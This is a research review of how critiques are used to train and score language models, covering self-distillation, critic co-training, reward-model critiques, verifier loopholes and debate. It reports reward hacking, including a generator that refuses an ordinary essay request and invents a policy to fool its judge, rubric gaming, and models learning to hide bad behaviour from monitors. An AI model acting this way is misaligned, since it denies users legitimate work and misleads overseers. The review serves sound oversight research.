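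In the controls that Kim and colleagues ran on writing tasks, described earlier, critiques written for the draft clearly improved the revisions, by contrast. Their generator, Qwen3-8B, is probably more capable than the 2022 models, so a capable generator can still benefit from critiques. The benefit seems to depend on whether the critique contains information that the instruction to revise does not.

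### Learning from text feedback in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can get more from critiques than fine-tuning on good revisions can, because it also learns from bad revisions. Song and colleagues found that rewarding a model for both its first and second attempts taught it to use critiques but did little to improve its unaided answers on logic puzzles. They developed two methods to improve the first attempt directly.

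Their self-distillation method trains the generator to produce its second attempts from the question alone. Each revision gets the advantage

Aᵢ = R(y′ᵢ) − m

where R(y′ᵢ) is the revision's reward and m is the average reward of the first answers. A positive advantage makes the revision more likely as an answer to the original question, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Standard GRPO would subtract the average reward of the revisions instead, which fails when the critiques work well. If each of eight revisions has a 90% chance of being correct, all eight are correct 43% of the time. Every advantage is then zero and the generator learns nothing, even if it still gets the question wrong without a critique. If the baseline is the average reward of the first answers, and two of the eight first answers were correct, each correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one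 gets −0.25.

The revisions also come from a generator that has read a critique, while training concerns the generator without one. An exact correction would multiply each revision's contribution by

G(y′ | x) / G(y′ | x, y, c)

This ratio is a product over every token, so it can become tiny. If each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. The correction would then give almost no weight to the revisions that the generator could not have written alone, which are the ones most worth learning. Song and colleagues left the ratio out, which made the training signal somewhat biased but much steadier, and gave better results than keeping the ratio within limits.

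Fine-tuning on correct revisions is a special case of this method. Correct revisions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, with no baseline, so wrong revisions don't affect training. Fine-tuning this way did worse than the full method in the researchers' tests.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the generator to predict the critique. It raises log G(c | x, y), the log-probability of the critique given the question and the answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. This helps most when successes are rare. On one puzzle, Binary Matrix, the untrained model succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts, so rewards alone gave it almost nothing to learn from. But every failed attempt still comes with a critique, and each word of it provides some training signal.

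The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt without a critic. The generator was Llama-3.1-8B, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the critiques. The training problems came from two mathematics datasets, DAPO and DeepMath.

| Task | Untrained | RL, one attempt | RL, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
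| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

Two-attempt training generally does little for first attempts, but Binary Matrix is an exception. On the other two puzzles, only the new methods made a large difference. Gains in mathematics were much smaller, between 2 and 8 points over one-attempt training. Song and colleagues point out that the test puzzles closely resemble those in training, while the mathematics problems do not. In creative writing, self-distillation scored 8.80 out of 10 on LitBench, compared with 8.40 for feedback modelling.

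Self-distillation worked much less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was almost 30 times the size of the generator, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, which reinforcement learning on scores alone cannot provide.

A generator trained with feedback modelling can also critique its own answers at deployment. Its accuracy rose over the first few rounds of self-critique and then levelled off.

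### Critique-GRPO and critique fine-tuning

With Critique-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.08% on average, compared with 42.66% with the best version of GRPO without critiques. Qwen3-8B scored 68.26%, compared with 64.46%. The timing of the revisions matters, since Qwen2.5-7B reached only 43.15% when the researchers finished ordinary training before fine-tuning it on revisions of the remaining failures.

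The critiques account for only part of this gain. When Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time to the 7-billion-parameter model, one random revision per question brought 0.6 points, and preferring correct revisions brought another 0.7. The remaining 3.1 points came from a weighting that strengthens the signal from words to which the generator still assigns low probability. That weighting applies only to revisions, so it depends on having them, but a method that handles revisions poorly would lose most of the benefit, however good its critic. Feedback limited to the word "incorrect" also produced about 40% of the total gain on both models.

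Training here did not require an expensive critic. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.98% after training with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model and 47.08% with critiques from GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B scored 68.13% with its own critiques, almost the same as with GPT-4o's.

Critique fine-tuning trains the model to write the critique instead of the revised answer. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o criticise answers of mixed quality to 50,000 questions, then trained three base models to reproduce the critiques. In the test, the models only answered questions. Their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points higher than with the best of three kinds of training on answers. This gain came even though about 20% of the 50 critiques the researchers read contained errors. Shortening the critiques to the length of ordinary answers lowered the score by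 only about 2 points, so the extra text does not explain the gain.

The trained models were still poor critics of their own work. When Wang and colleagues had them criticise and refine their answers at deployment, the models did worse than when they answered directly. The advantage of critique fine-tuning over training on answers may also depend on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used less training data, critique fine-tuning beat training on expert solutions by 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B but trailed it by 2.0 points for Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length before it answers.

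### Why a fixed critic goes stale

In most of these experiments the critic stays the same while the generator improves, so a critic suited to the generator's early mistakes may give little useful feedback on later ones. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how mistakes changed as a model learned to act in four simulated environments. They collected its failures from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each, and mapped the descriptions by similarity of meaning. The failures became fewer, and their kinds also changed. In online shopping and web search, the most common kinds changed almost completely. The change was smaller in household tasks and science experiments because some errors persisted throughout training.

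In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the right answer from a pair, using answers from older generators that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems. They then tested the judges on answers from stronger, mostly newer generators that solved 42–50%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods.

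Judges do worse mainly because of a mismatch between the answers they learned from and the answers they have to judge. Judges trained on the stronger generators did worse on the weaker generators' answers in eight of the nine cases, which counts against the explanation that stronger generators' answers are harder to judge.

Retraining judges on the stronger generators' answers raised their accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 points. A developer may not need to train a new judge from scratch. When Singh and colleagues gave the old judges further training on the new answers, two of the three models came within a point of a newly trained judge, and the other stayed 3.3 points behind. Accuracy was up to 10.2 points lower on questions that the judge had not seen in training, so a refreshed training set needs new questions as well as new answers. These judges give verdicts, and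 the study did not test whether written advice becomes outdated at the same rate.

### Training the critic and the generator together

ECHO, the method of Li and colleagues, updates the critic along with the generator at every training step. The generator attempts a task, and an external scorer scores the attempt between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The generator then retries the task once with each critique, which gives eight new scores. The generator learns from the differences between those scores, and the critic learns which critiques led to better attempts.

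The critic's reward for a critique that leads to a score of s₁ is

ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)]

where η is 0.1. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, because the last flaws are the hardest to find. Training compares critiques of the same attempt, so s₀ cancels out and the formula's effect is to make nearly perfect second attempts stand out within the group. When Li and colleagues rewarded the plain difference s₁ − s₀ instead, the final score fell from 90.03 to 86.69 in online shopping and from 82.88 to 78.55 in science experiments.

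The table gives the final scores of a 4-billion-parameter generator.

| Environment | RL without a critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| DeepSearch (web search) | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

A frozen critic was worse than no critic in science experiments, including with a 7-billion-parameter generator. Staleness may not explain all of the damage, because the critic starts as a copy of the untrained generator and never learns to criticise if it is frozen from the beginning. The training curves are better evidence that staleness matters, since the online shopping run with the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind later. The experiment by Polezhaev and colleagues separates the two causes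 more cleanly, because their old critic was fully trained and still helped an improved agent far less than a new critic did.

The critiques became more specific as the generator improved. On WebShop, the share of critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, a second attempt raised the score by an average of 7.54 points with a critique and 0.23 points without one. Training with a critic took 11% to 25% longer than training without one.

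Kim and colleagues instead alternate between training the critic and training the generator. They train the critic against the current generator, using the reward described earlier. The critic then helps the generator revise its drafts, and a judge that cannot see the critiques selects the revisions it rates above their drafts. The generator trains on 2,000 of these draft and revision pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the revision more likely and the draft less likely. After three rounds, the researchers test the generator without the critic.

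The table shows the Qwen3-8B generator's scores out of 100 on WritingBench. Every method that trained the generator used 6,000 pairs in total.

| Critic that guided the revisions | Score after training |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 72.33 |
| 8B critic trained for a 3B Llama generator | 74.62 |
| 8B critic trained for a 4B Qwen generator | 75.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B with no critic training | 75.41 |
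| 8B critic trained for this generator | 75.96 |
| 8B critic retrained in each round | 76.72 |

Most of the 4.39-point gain came from training on revisions at all. Using a large model with no special training as the critic produced 3.08 points, and retraining the critic in each round added only 0.76. The benefit of retraining the critic was clearer in human judgments than in the scores. Three student annotators compared answers to 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the generator with the retrained critic in 36 cases and the one with a fixed critic in 5.

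The table also shows that a trained critic is less useful to a generator it was not trained with. The two critics trained for smaller generators did worse than the 120-billion-parameter model, which had no training as a critic. A developer who cannot train a critic for the current generator may do better by prompting a large model than by reusing a critic from another project.

Both methods reward the critic for helping the generator, whereas debate can reward it for beating the generator. Updating the critic keeps its advice relevant but doesn't correct errors in the scorer. Li and colleagues note that if their external scorer is biased, the critic may learn to exploit the bias, and the effects may carry over to the generator.

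### Whether a model amplifies its own failures

When a model writes the feedback that it or its successor learns from, the gaps in knowledge or values that produce a bad answer can also cause the critique to miss the problem. Training on the revised answers may then reinforce the failure, and the next round of training starts from the altered model.

Suppose two kinds of flaw each appear in 10% of a model's answers. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, catches 90% of the first kind and none of the second. If revision repairs everything the critic catches and training transfers the repairs fully, the first kind falls to 1% and the second stays at 10%. Further rounds will hardly help, because the critic misses almost all of the remaining flaws.

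A failure grows over repeated rounds of training only if the critic pushes answers in the wrong direction, for example by objecting to correct ones. If each round fixes a constant share of wrong answers and breaks a constant share of correct ones, with no other check, training moves accuracy towards the same break-even point as repeated rounds at deployment. A model that starts above that point gets worse. In a mild real case, Constitutional AI turned a model's preferences into a reward, and training on it made stock reassurance more common than intended. A model that deliberately hid bad behaviour could do more harm by writing critiques that leave that behaviour alone.

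A model can learn from its own feedback without being the final judge of it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had reasoning models criticise their own answers and kept only the critiques whose verdicts matched the answer key. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on its own filtered critiques raised its average on four benchmarks from 58.5% to 61.7%, while training it on the same number of its own correct answers raised the average to only 59.1%. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 68.1% to 69.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only half a percentage point. The filter checks only the verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still gets through.

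This reply is convincing for mathematics and for code with good tests. It is much weaker for harmlessness, honesty or writing, which have no answer key. Bai and colleagues made AI supervision conditional on the supervisor keeping pace with the model's capabilities and remaining aligned with human goals. In their procedure, people wrote the principles, labelled helpfulness and compared the finished models, but nobody checked the individual revisions or the harmlessness choices. A fault shared by the generator and the feedback model could therefore have reached the finished assistant, and the crowdworkers would have found it only if it appeared in their conversations.

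## Using critiques to set rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a generator learns from a score, and a critique can make that score more accurate even if the generator never reads the critique. Either a person reads the critique before grading the output, or a model writes the critique and then scores the output itself.

### Critiques that help people grade

A generator trained on human grades can learn to write whatever looks good to the graders, including answers with flaws they tend to miss. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a critic could help people notice more of these flaws. The task was to summarise what a passage says about one topic, and they collected more than 6,000 such questions about stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. In one story, a quiet king turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the story's setting mentioned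 only a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

The researchers fine-tuned one model on human examples of writing summaries, judging whether a summary has flaws, writing and judging critiques, and revising summaries. The critic and the generator therefore had the same weights and knowledge.

In the main experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries of longer passages, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate error that was hard to detect. With the critiques, people reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries with critiques and 54% without, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but people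 also found more serious ones.

Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, since a grader who reads eight critiques may accept a wrong one. The misleading summaries help check this because their writers recorded the error they planted in each. People found that error 27% of the time alone and 45% with critiques. The share of reported flaws that were judged valid was about the same (73% alone, 71% with critiques). The critiques helped without making people noticeably more gullible, but even with critiques people missed the planted error more than half the time.

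Saunders and colleagues did not go on to train the summariser on the new ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether better grading would have led to better summaries. Summaries are also fairly easy to grade, which leaves little room for a critic to help. (OpenAI's CriticGPT later applied the same idea to code.)

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked with the team, thought this was probably the best published example of AI helping people to evaluate AI outputs on a realistic task. He called the result promising but said it did not yet convincingly show that the approach would work in practice. The most direct test would measure how much critiques make people's ratings faster and more accurate, as judged by others who read the text carefully. According to Christiano, the team tried this, but the effects were so small that a clear result would have taken a huge amount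 of human time.

### Flaws that the critic does not explain

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the model generates answers, discriminates between good and bad ones, and critiques them. They measured all three abilities by the quality of the summaries that result:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single summary.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the summary that the model picks from two, using its own estimate of whether each contains a flaw.
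- **Critique:** the quality of the summary picked from two when the model criticises both and a person judges how serious each valid criticism is.

If a model is better at discrimination than critique, it can tell that one answer is worse without explaining why in a way that a person accepts. Saunders and colleagues found this gap for summaries and for a logic problem called 3-SAT, but critique gave better results for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. However, the gap for summaries did not shrink as models got larger.

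A critic model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words. A human grader who relies on its critiques will miss these flaws, so training will not discourage them. Using the model's own estimate of quality as the reward could penalise more of them, but nobody could check the reasons behind the estimate. The estimate may also depend on irrelevant clues. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a labeller's writing style and use it to guess how good a summary is.

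### Writing a critique before the score

Reinforcement learning can require hundreds of thousands of scores, usually too many for people to provide. A reward model can provide them, but a conventional one gives only a number. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, to write its reasons before giving a score. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes the principles it will apply, criticises the answers against those principles, and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

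In training, the model receives a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer known to be best, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer, the model's score must match the known score to earn the reward of 1. The reward is based only on the scores, not on the principles or critique the model writes.

Writing the reasons also makes it useful to sample the model several times, because it can apply different principles each time. Most conventional reward models return the same score every time, so sampling them again adds nothing. The researchers add up the scores from all the samples. If three samples give answer A scores of 7, 5 and 6, and answer B scores of 6, 8 and 7, B wins by 21 to 18, although the first sample preferred A. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which samples had judged correctly, and added up only the scores from the half it rated highest.

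The benchmarks measure how often a reward model prefers the better answer. The 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.9 on average with one sample, 71.0 with 32, and 72.8 with 32 samples and the filter. GPT-4o scored 71.3. On questions with verifiable answers, however, a conventional reward model of the same size scored 66.7, compared with 63.2 for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 samples and the filter. All of these tests used fixed sets of answers, and training a generator with DeepSeek-GRM was left to future work.

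### Checking that the criticisms are real

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a generator this way to write mathematical proofs. An answer key is of little use for proofs because a flawed argument can reach the right answer, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the errors it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

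Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the critic earned

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the critic's score and s is the mathematicians' score. This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its fourth step is false. A critic that wrongly objects to the second step and gives the proof 0 still receives the full reward.

The researchers closed the loophole with a second verifier, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws a critique reports are real and justify its score. They trained it on critiques that mathematicians had graded. They multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a critique whose objections are all invented gets no reward even if its score is right. The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these grades, so some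 of the increase may come from critiques that get higher grades without being more accurate.

The generator learns from the critic's score for its proof, and also from an assessment that it writes of its own work. If both follow the required format, its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (meta-verifier's grade for its assessment)

A generator earns a reward of 1 if it writes a correct proof and assesses it accurately. If the proof is wrong, the generator earns 0.24 for accurately explaining the errors, and nothing if it claims the proof is correct and the critic detects the error. But a wrong proof also earns 1 if neither the critic nor the meta-verifier detects the error, so the reliability of the reward depends on how often that happens.

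As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the critic needed new examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by running the critic many times on each proof and keeping the objections that most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed. If one run of the critic finds a flaw 5% of the time, 64 independent runs find it at least once 96% of the time, but repetition does not help with a flaw that the critic never notices. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

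Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the results are more convincing than the critic's own scores. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The model used a lot of computation at test time, with up to 16 rounds of revision, and the results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

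### How a generator exploits a scorer's mistakes

A generator learns whatever the scorer rewards, including its mistakes. Suppose that a share p of the generator's outputs are right, and that the scorer accepts a share t of right outputs and a share u of wrong ones. If accepted outputs earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is

pt + (1 − p)u = u + p(t − u)

If the errors are random, t and u stay fixed, so the generator can increase its reward only by raising p, provided t is greater than u. These errors make the reward less sensitive to quality, which slows learning, but they don't change what the generator should learn.

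If the scorer makes the same mistake whenever an output has a certain feature, the generator can increase its reward by adding that feature to wrong outputs instead of getting more outputs right. For example, assume that half of the outputs are right, the scorer accepts 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.50. Getting another 10% of all outputs right raises it to 0.58, while finding a phrase that makes the scorer accept every wrong output raises it to 0.95.

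Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied training with rewards set by a model. Their standard of quality was the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges first wrote an analysis, which they had usually learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's analyses. Each small judge's scores then served as rewards for training generators for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, gpt-oss-120b scored the generators' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

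Most generators eventually received close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. For generators trained with non-reasoning judges, the strong judge's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. For generators trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the strong judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

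The fast rise came from a trick that the researchers found throughout the 100 outputs they inspected from a Llama generator with 8 billion parameters. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits, for example, the generator refused and cited a platform policy against writing text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a policy that prohibited the exact request. The strong judge treated the policy as real and gave the output a 9. Its instructions already included checking for outputs crafted to win high scores, and further warnings did not help.

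The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged answers to prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, the generator scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder prompts. Another generator, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a similar trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

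The table compares how well some of the small judges agreed with the strong judge before anyone trained a generator against them. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with strong judge | Strong judge's scores kept rising |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | No |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with written criteria | 89.72 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.99 | No |
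| 4B, reasoning, imitating the strong judge | 85.94 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the strong judge | 89.34 | Yes |

A judge's agreement with the strong judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict what happened in training. Imitating the strong judge's reasoning seems to matter most, probably because a judge that learned this reasoning also learned its weaknesses. Outputs that exploited those weaknesses then scored well with both judges. Judges trained without this imitation had weaknesses that the strong judge did not share, so the strong judge gave lower scores to outputs that exploited them.

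### Scoring against a list of criteria

A developer can have the scorer check an answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, instead of rating it as a whole. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter generator this way on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, checked the criteria in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checked them in others. A panel of three models from different companies checked the same answers but had no influence on training.

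With the weak scorer, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the scorer judged the generator to have newly satisfied. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong scorer, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical benchmark, the generator trained with the weak scorer peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with the strong scorer was still improving at the end of training.

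The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For instance, an answer might recommend a drug but omit the dose when the criterion required both. The strong scorer made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the types of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions.

A better scorer cannot correct a poor rubric. The research survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, on 78.4% of prompts, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the generator trained with the strong scorer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training made answers more complete but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded an answer for including something, which may have led the generator to add more claims.

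### Whether training and deployment need different critics

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI advise against using one critic for both jobs, because a training check should favour recall while a deployed reviewer should favour precision. They also point out that a training check can have access to extra details about the task, such as exactly what the code is supposed to do. A deployed reviewer often has to infer this from incomplete instructions, so it should avoid presenting its guess about what the programmer wanted as fact.

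Experiments support the claim about recall. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a perfect checker, then added specific faults to the checker. When the checker rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

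The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much damage it did. A checker that accepted near misses more often on one side of the right answer than the other could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them equally on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau.

Results from training on code are less clear. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares two model-based checkers used to train an 8-billion-parameter generator. The smaller checker accepted most correct programs, but more of the programs it accepted were wrong than with the larger checker. The generator trained with the smaller checker peaked at 0.704 on real tests, compared with 0.871 with the larger one. Each checker was used in only one run, so wrongly accepted programs may not explain the difference.

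In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), models trained with incomplete test suites still improved and did not exploit the gaps more over time. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so a larger model or a longer run might find gaps that they missed.

False alarms also slow learning in training, especially on hard questions, which the generator has the most to learn from. Suppose a generator attempts each question eight times and solves hard ones 2% of the time. About 15% of the hard questions then produce at least one right answer to learn from. If the check rejects half of all right answers, that share falls by nearly half, to about 8%. For questions that the generator solves a quarter of the time, the same rejection rate lowers the share by only about a quarter, from 90% to 66%.

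Consistent false alarms can also change how a model writes without lowering its accuracy. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that rejects correct answers in English. A model could earn full reward from it by answering correctly in another language, which would not suit English-speaking users. The overly cautious code that Trębacz and colleagues warn about could arise in the same way.

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that training and deployment do not always need different critics, because its final model also checks its own proofs at test time. A mathematical problem usually states everything a proof has to establish, so the critic does not need to infer what the user wants. False alarms mostly waste computation, since the system handles the criticisms itself. OpenAI's argument is more convincing for code review, where requirements are often unstated and people have to read every comment.

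### Keeping a critic out of training

Training a critic separately does not by itself make it an independent check. Suppose 100 of a generator's outputs contain serious flaws and the training critic consistently catches 80 of them. If training removes all 80, the same critic will catch none of the remaining 20 at deployment. An unrelated critic that also catches 80% of flaws would find 16 of them. A version of the training critic adjusted to raise fewer false alarms would probably find hardly any, since it mostly reports fewer flaws rather than different ones.

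OpenAI's comparison of its reviewer's comments on model-written and human-written code, described earlier, cannot show whether the generator has learned to avoid the checks. If the reviewer starts making fewer useful comments on model-written code, the code may have improved, or its flaws may have become harder for the reviewer to detect.

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide bad behaviour rather than avoid it. A developer can therefore keep one critic out of training and use it only to test the trained model.

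The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an example to explain the benefit of keeping a test out of training. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training methods produce a good model, meaning one with the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones, but a small change to a bad model is enough to make it pass. If the developer trains against the test, bad models learn to pass it, and a model that passes is still only about 10% likely to be good. If the developer uses the test only at the end and discards the models that fail, 9 good models and 9 bad ones pass out of every 100, so a model that passes is 50% likely to be good.

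The improvement depends on the starting odds. In the post's example, if only 1% of models are good and they are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is good to only 2%. A commenter also objects that the methods may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, a developer still has a 65% chance of getting a pass within ten attempts.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some tests are more useful in training and others are better kept out of it. A developer with several critics could set rewards with the critic whose errors are hardest to exploit and keep a different one for testing.

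The judge experiments suggest that the held-out critic should not be the model that taught the training critic, because judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b produced generators that could also mislead gpt-oss-120b. Using a critic from a different company is not enough either, since the trick also worked on GPT-4.1. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced their dependence on any single model by using a panel from three companies. Someone also needs to read the outputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the invented policies in every output they inspected, so reading even a few would have revealed them.

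Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that requires no outside critic. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the generator learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In training with the weak scorer, the difference stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak scorer's own scores were still rising, so they gave no reason to stop. Developers can use a held-out critic or a signal like this to decide when to stop training. Debate is instead meant to improve the reward itself by training an opponent to expose misleading answers.

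## Setting the critic against the generator: debate

In debate, the critic earns reward when a judge rejects the generator's answer, whereas the critics trained alongside a generator in earlier experiments earned reward when their advice improved the answer. No one revises the answer in debate, so the generator can keep its reward only by writing answers that withstand the critic's objections.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for questions that people cannot judge without help. They hoped that a judge who can't tell whether an answer is right could still tell which of two capable opponents has the better argument about it.

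### The game and the argument for it

Two models read a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and one model can learn both roles by playing against itself. After training, the developer can stop the game once the model has answered, because the rest of the debate only served to produce a reward.

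Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One player proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first player replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one player has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the players considered strongest, not a full list of each place's advantages.

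The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend whichever part of the lie the opponent picks, and the opponent needs only one part that fails. Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers as an example. Suppose a player claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can't count them all, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The player has to state a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one stated count must be wrong if the two add up to 173. The opponent picks a wrong half, the player splits it again, and after ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A player who gave the true count would have won, because every smaller count would also have been right.

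Most questions don't split up so neatly, and Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question. The judge may already believe the lie, the dispute may depend on a concept the judge doesn't understand, or the answer may require weighing many pieces of evidence together. Debate also trains models to be convincing, which sounds like training them to deceive. Rewarding both players for appearing honest would be worse, since they could then agree on the same lie and neither would have a reason to expose it.

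In their one experiment, two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### One answer and one critique

The shortest debate about a proposed answer has two moves. The generator answers and the critic objects. Write J(x, y, c) for the probability that the judge accepts answer y to task x after reading critique c. If both players play perfectly, the result is

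max over y of [ min over c of J(x, y, c) ]

The generator picks the answer that holds up best against its most damaging critique. This is already more powerful than judging an answer without a critique. For example, a judge who can only compare two destinations can find the best of a thousand, because the critic can beat any choice but the best by naming a better one. Irving and colleagues show that, at least in theory, further rounds let the same judge settle still harder questions.

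Suppose a judge on its own accepts a right answer 80% of the time and a convincing wrong one 90% of the time. Training against this judge favours the wrong answer. If the best available critiques lower these figures to 70% and 20%, training favours the right one. But if the critic can also persuade the judge to reject the right answer, cutting its acceptance rate to 10%, training favours the wrong answer again. Debate therefore needs a judge that is persuaded more by real flaws than by invented ones.

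### Prover-verifier games

A related method uses an adversary but no critique. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on grade-school mathematics in two roles, helpful and sneaky. It was rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that a small judge model accepted, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the judge accepted. Between rounds, they used the answer key to retrain the judge to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. During training, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

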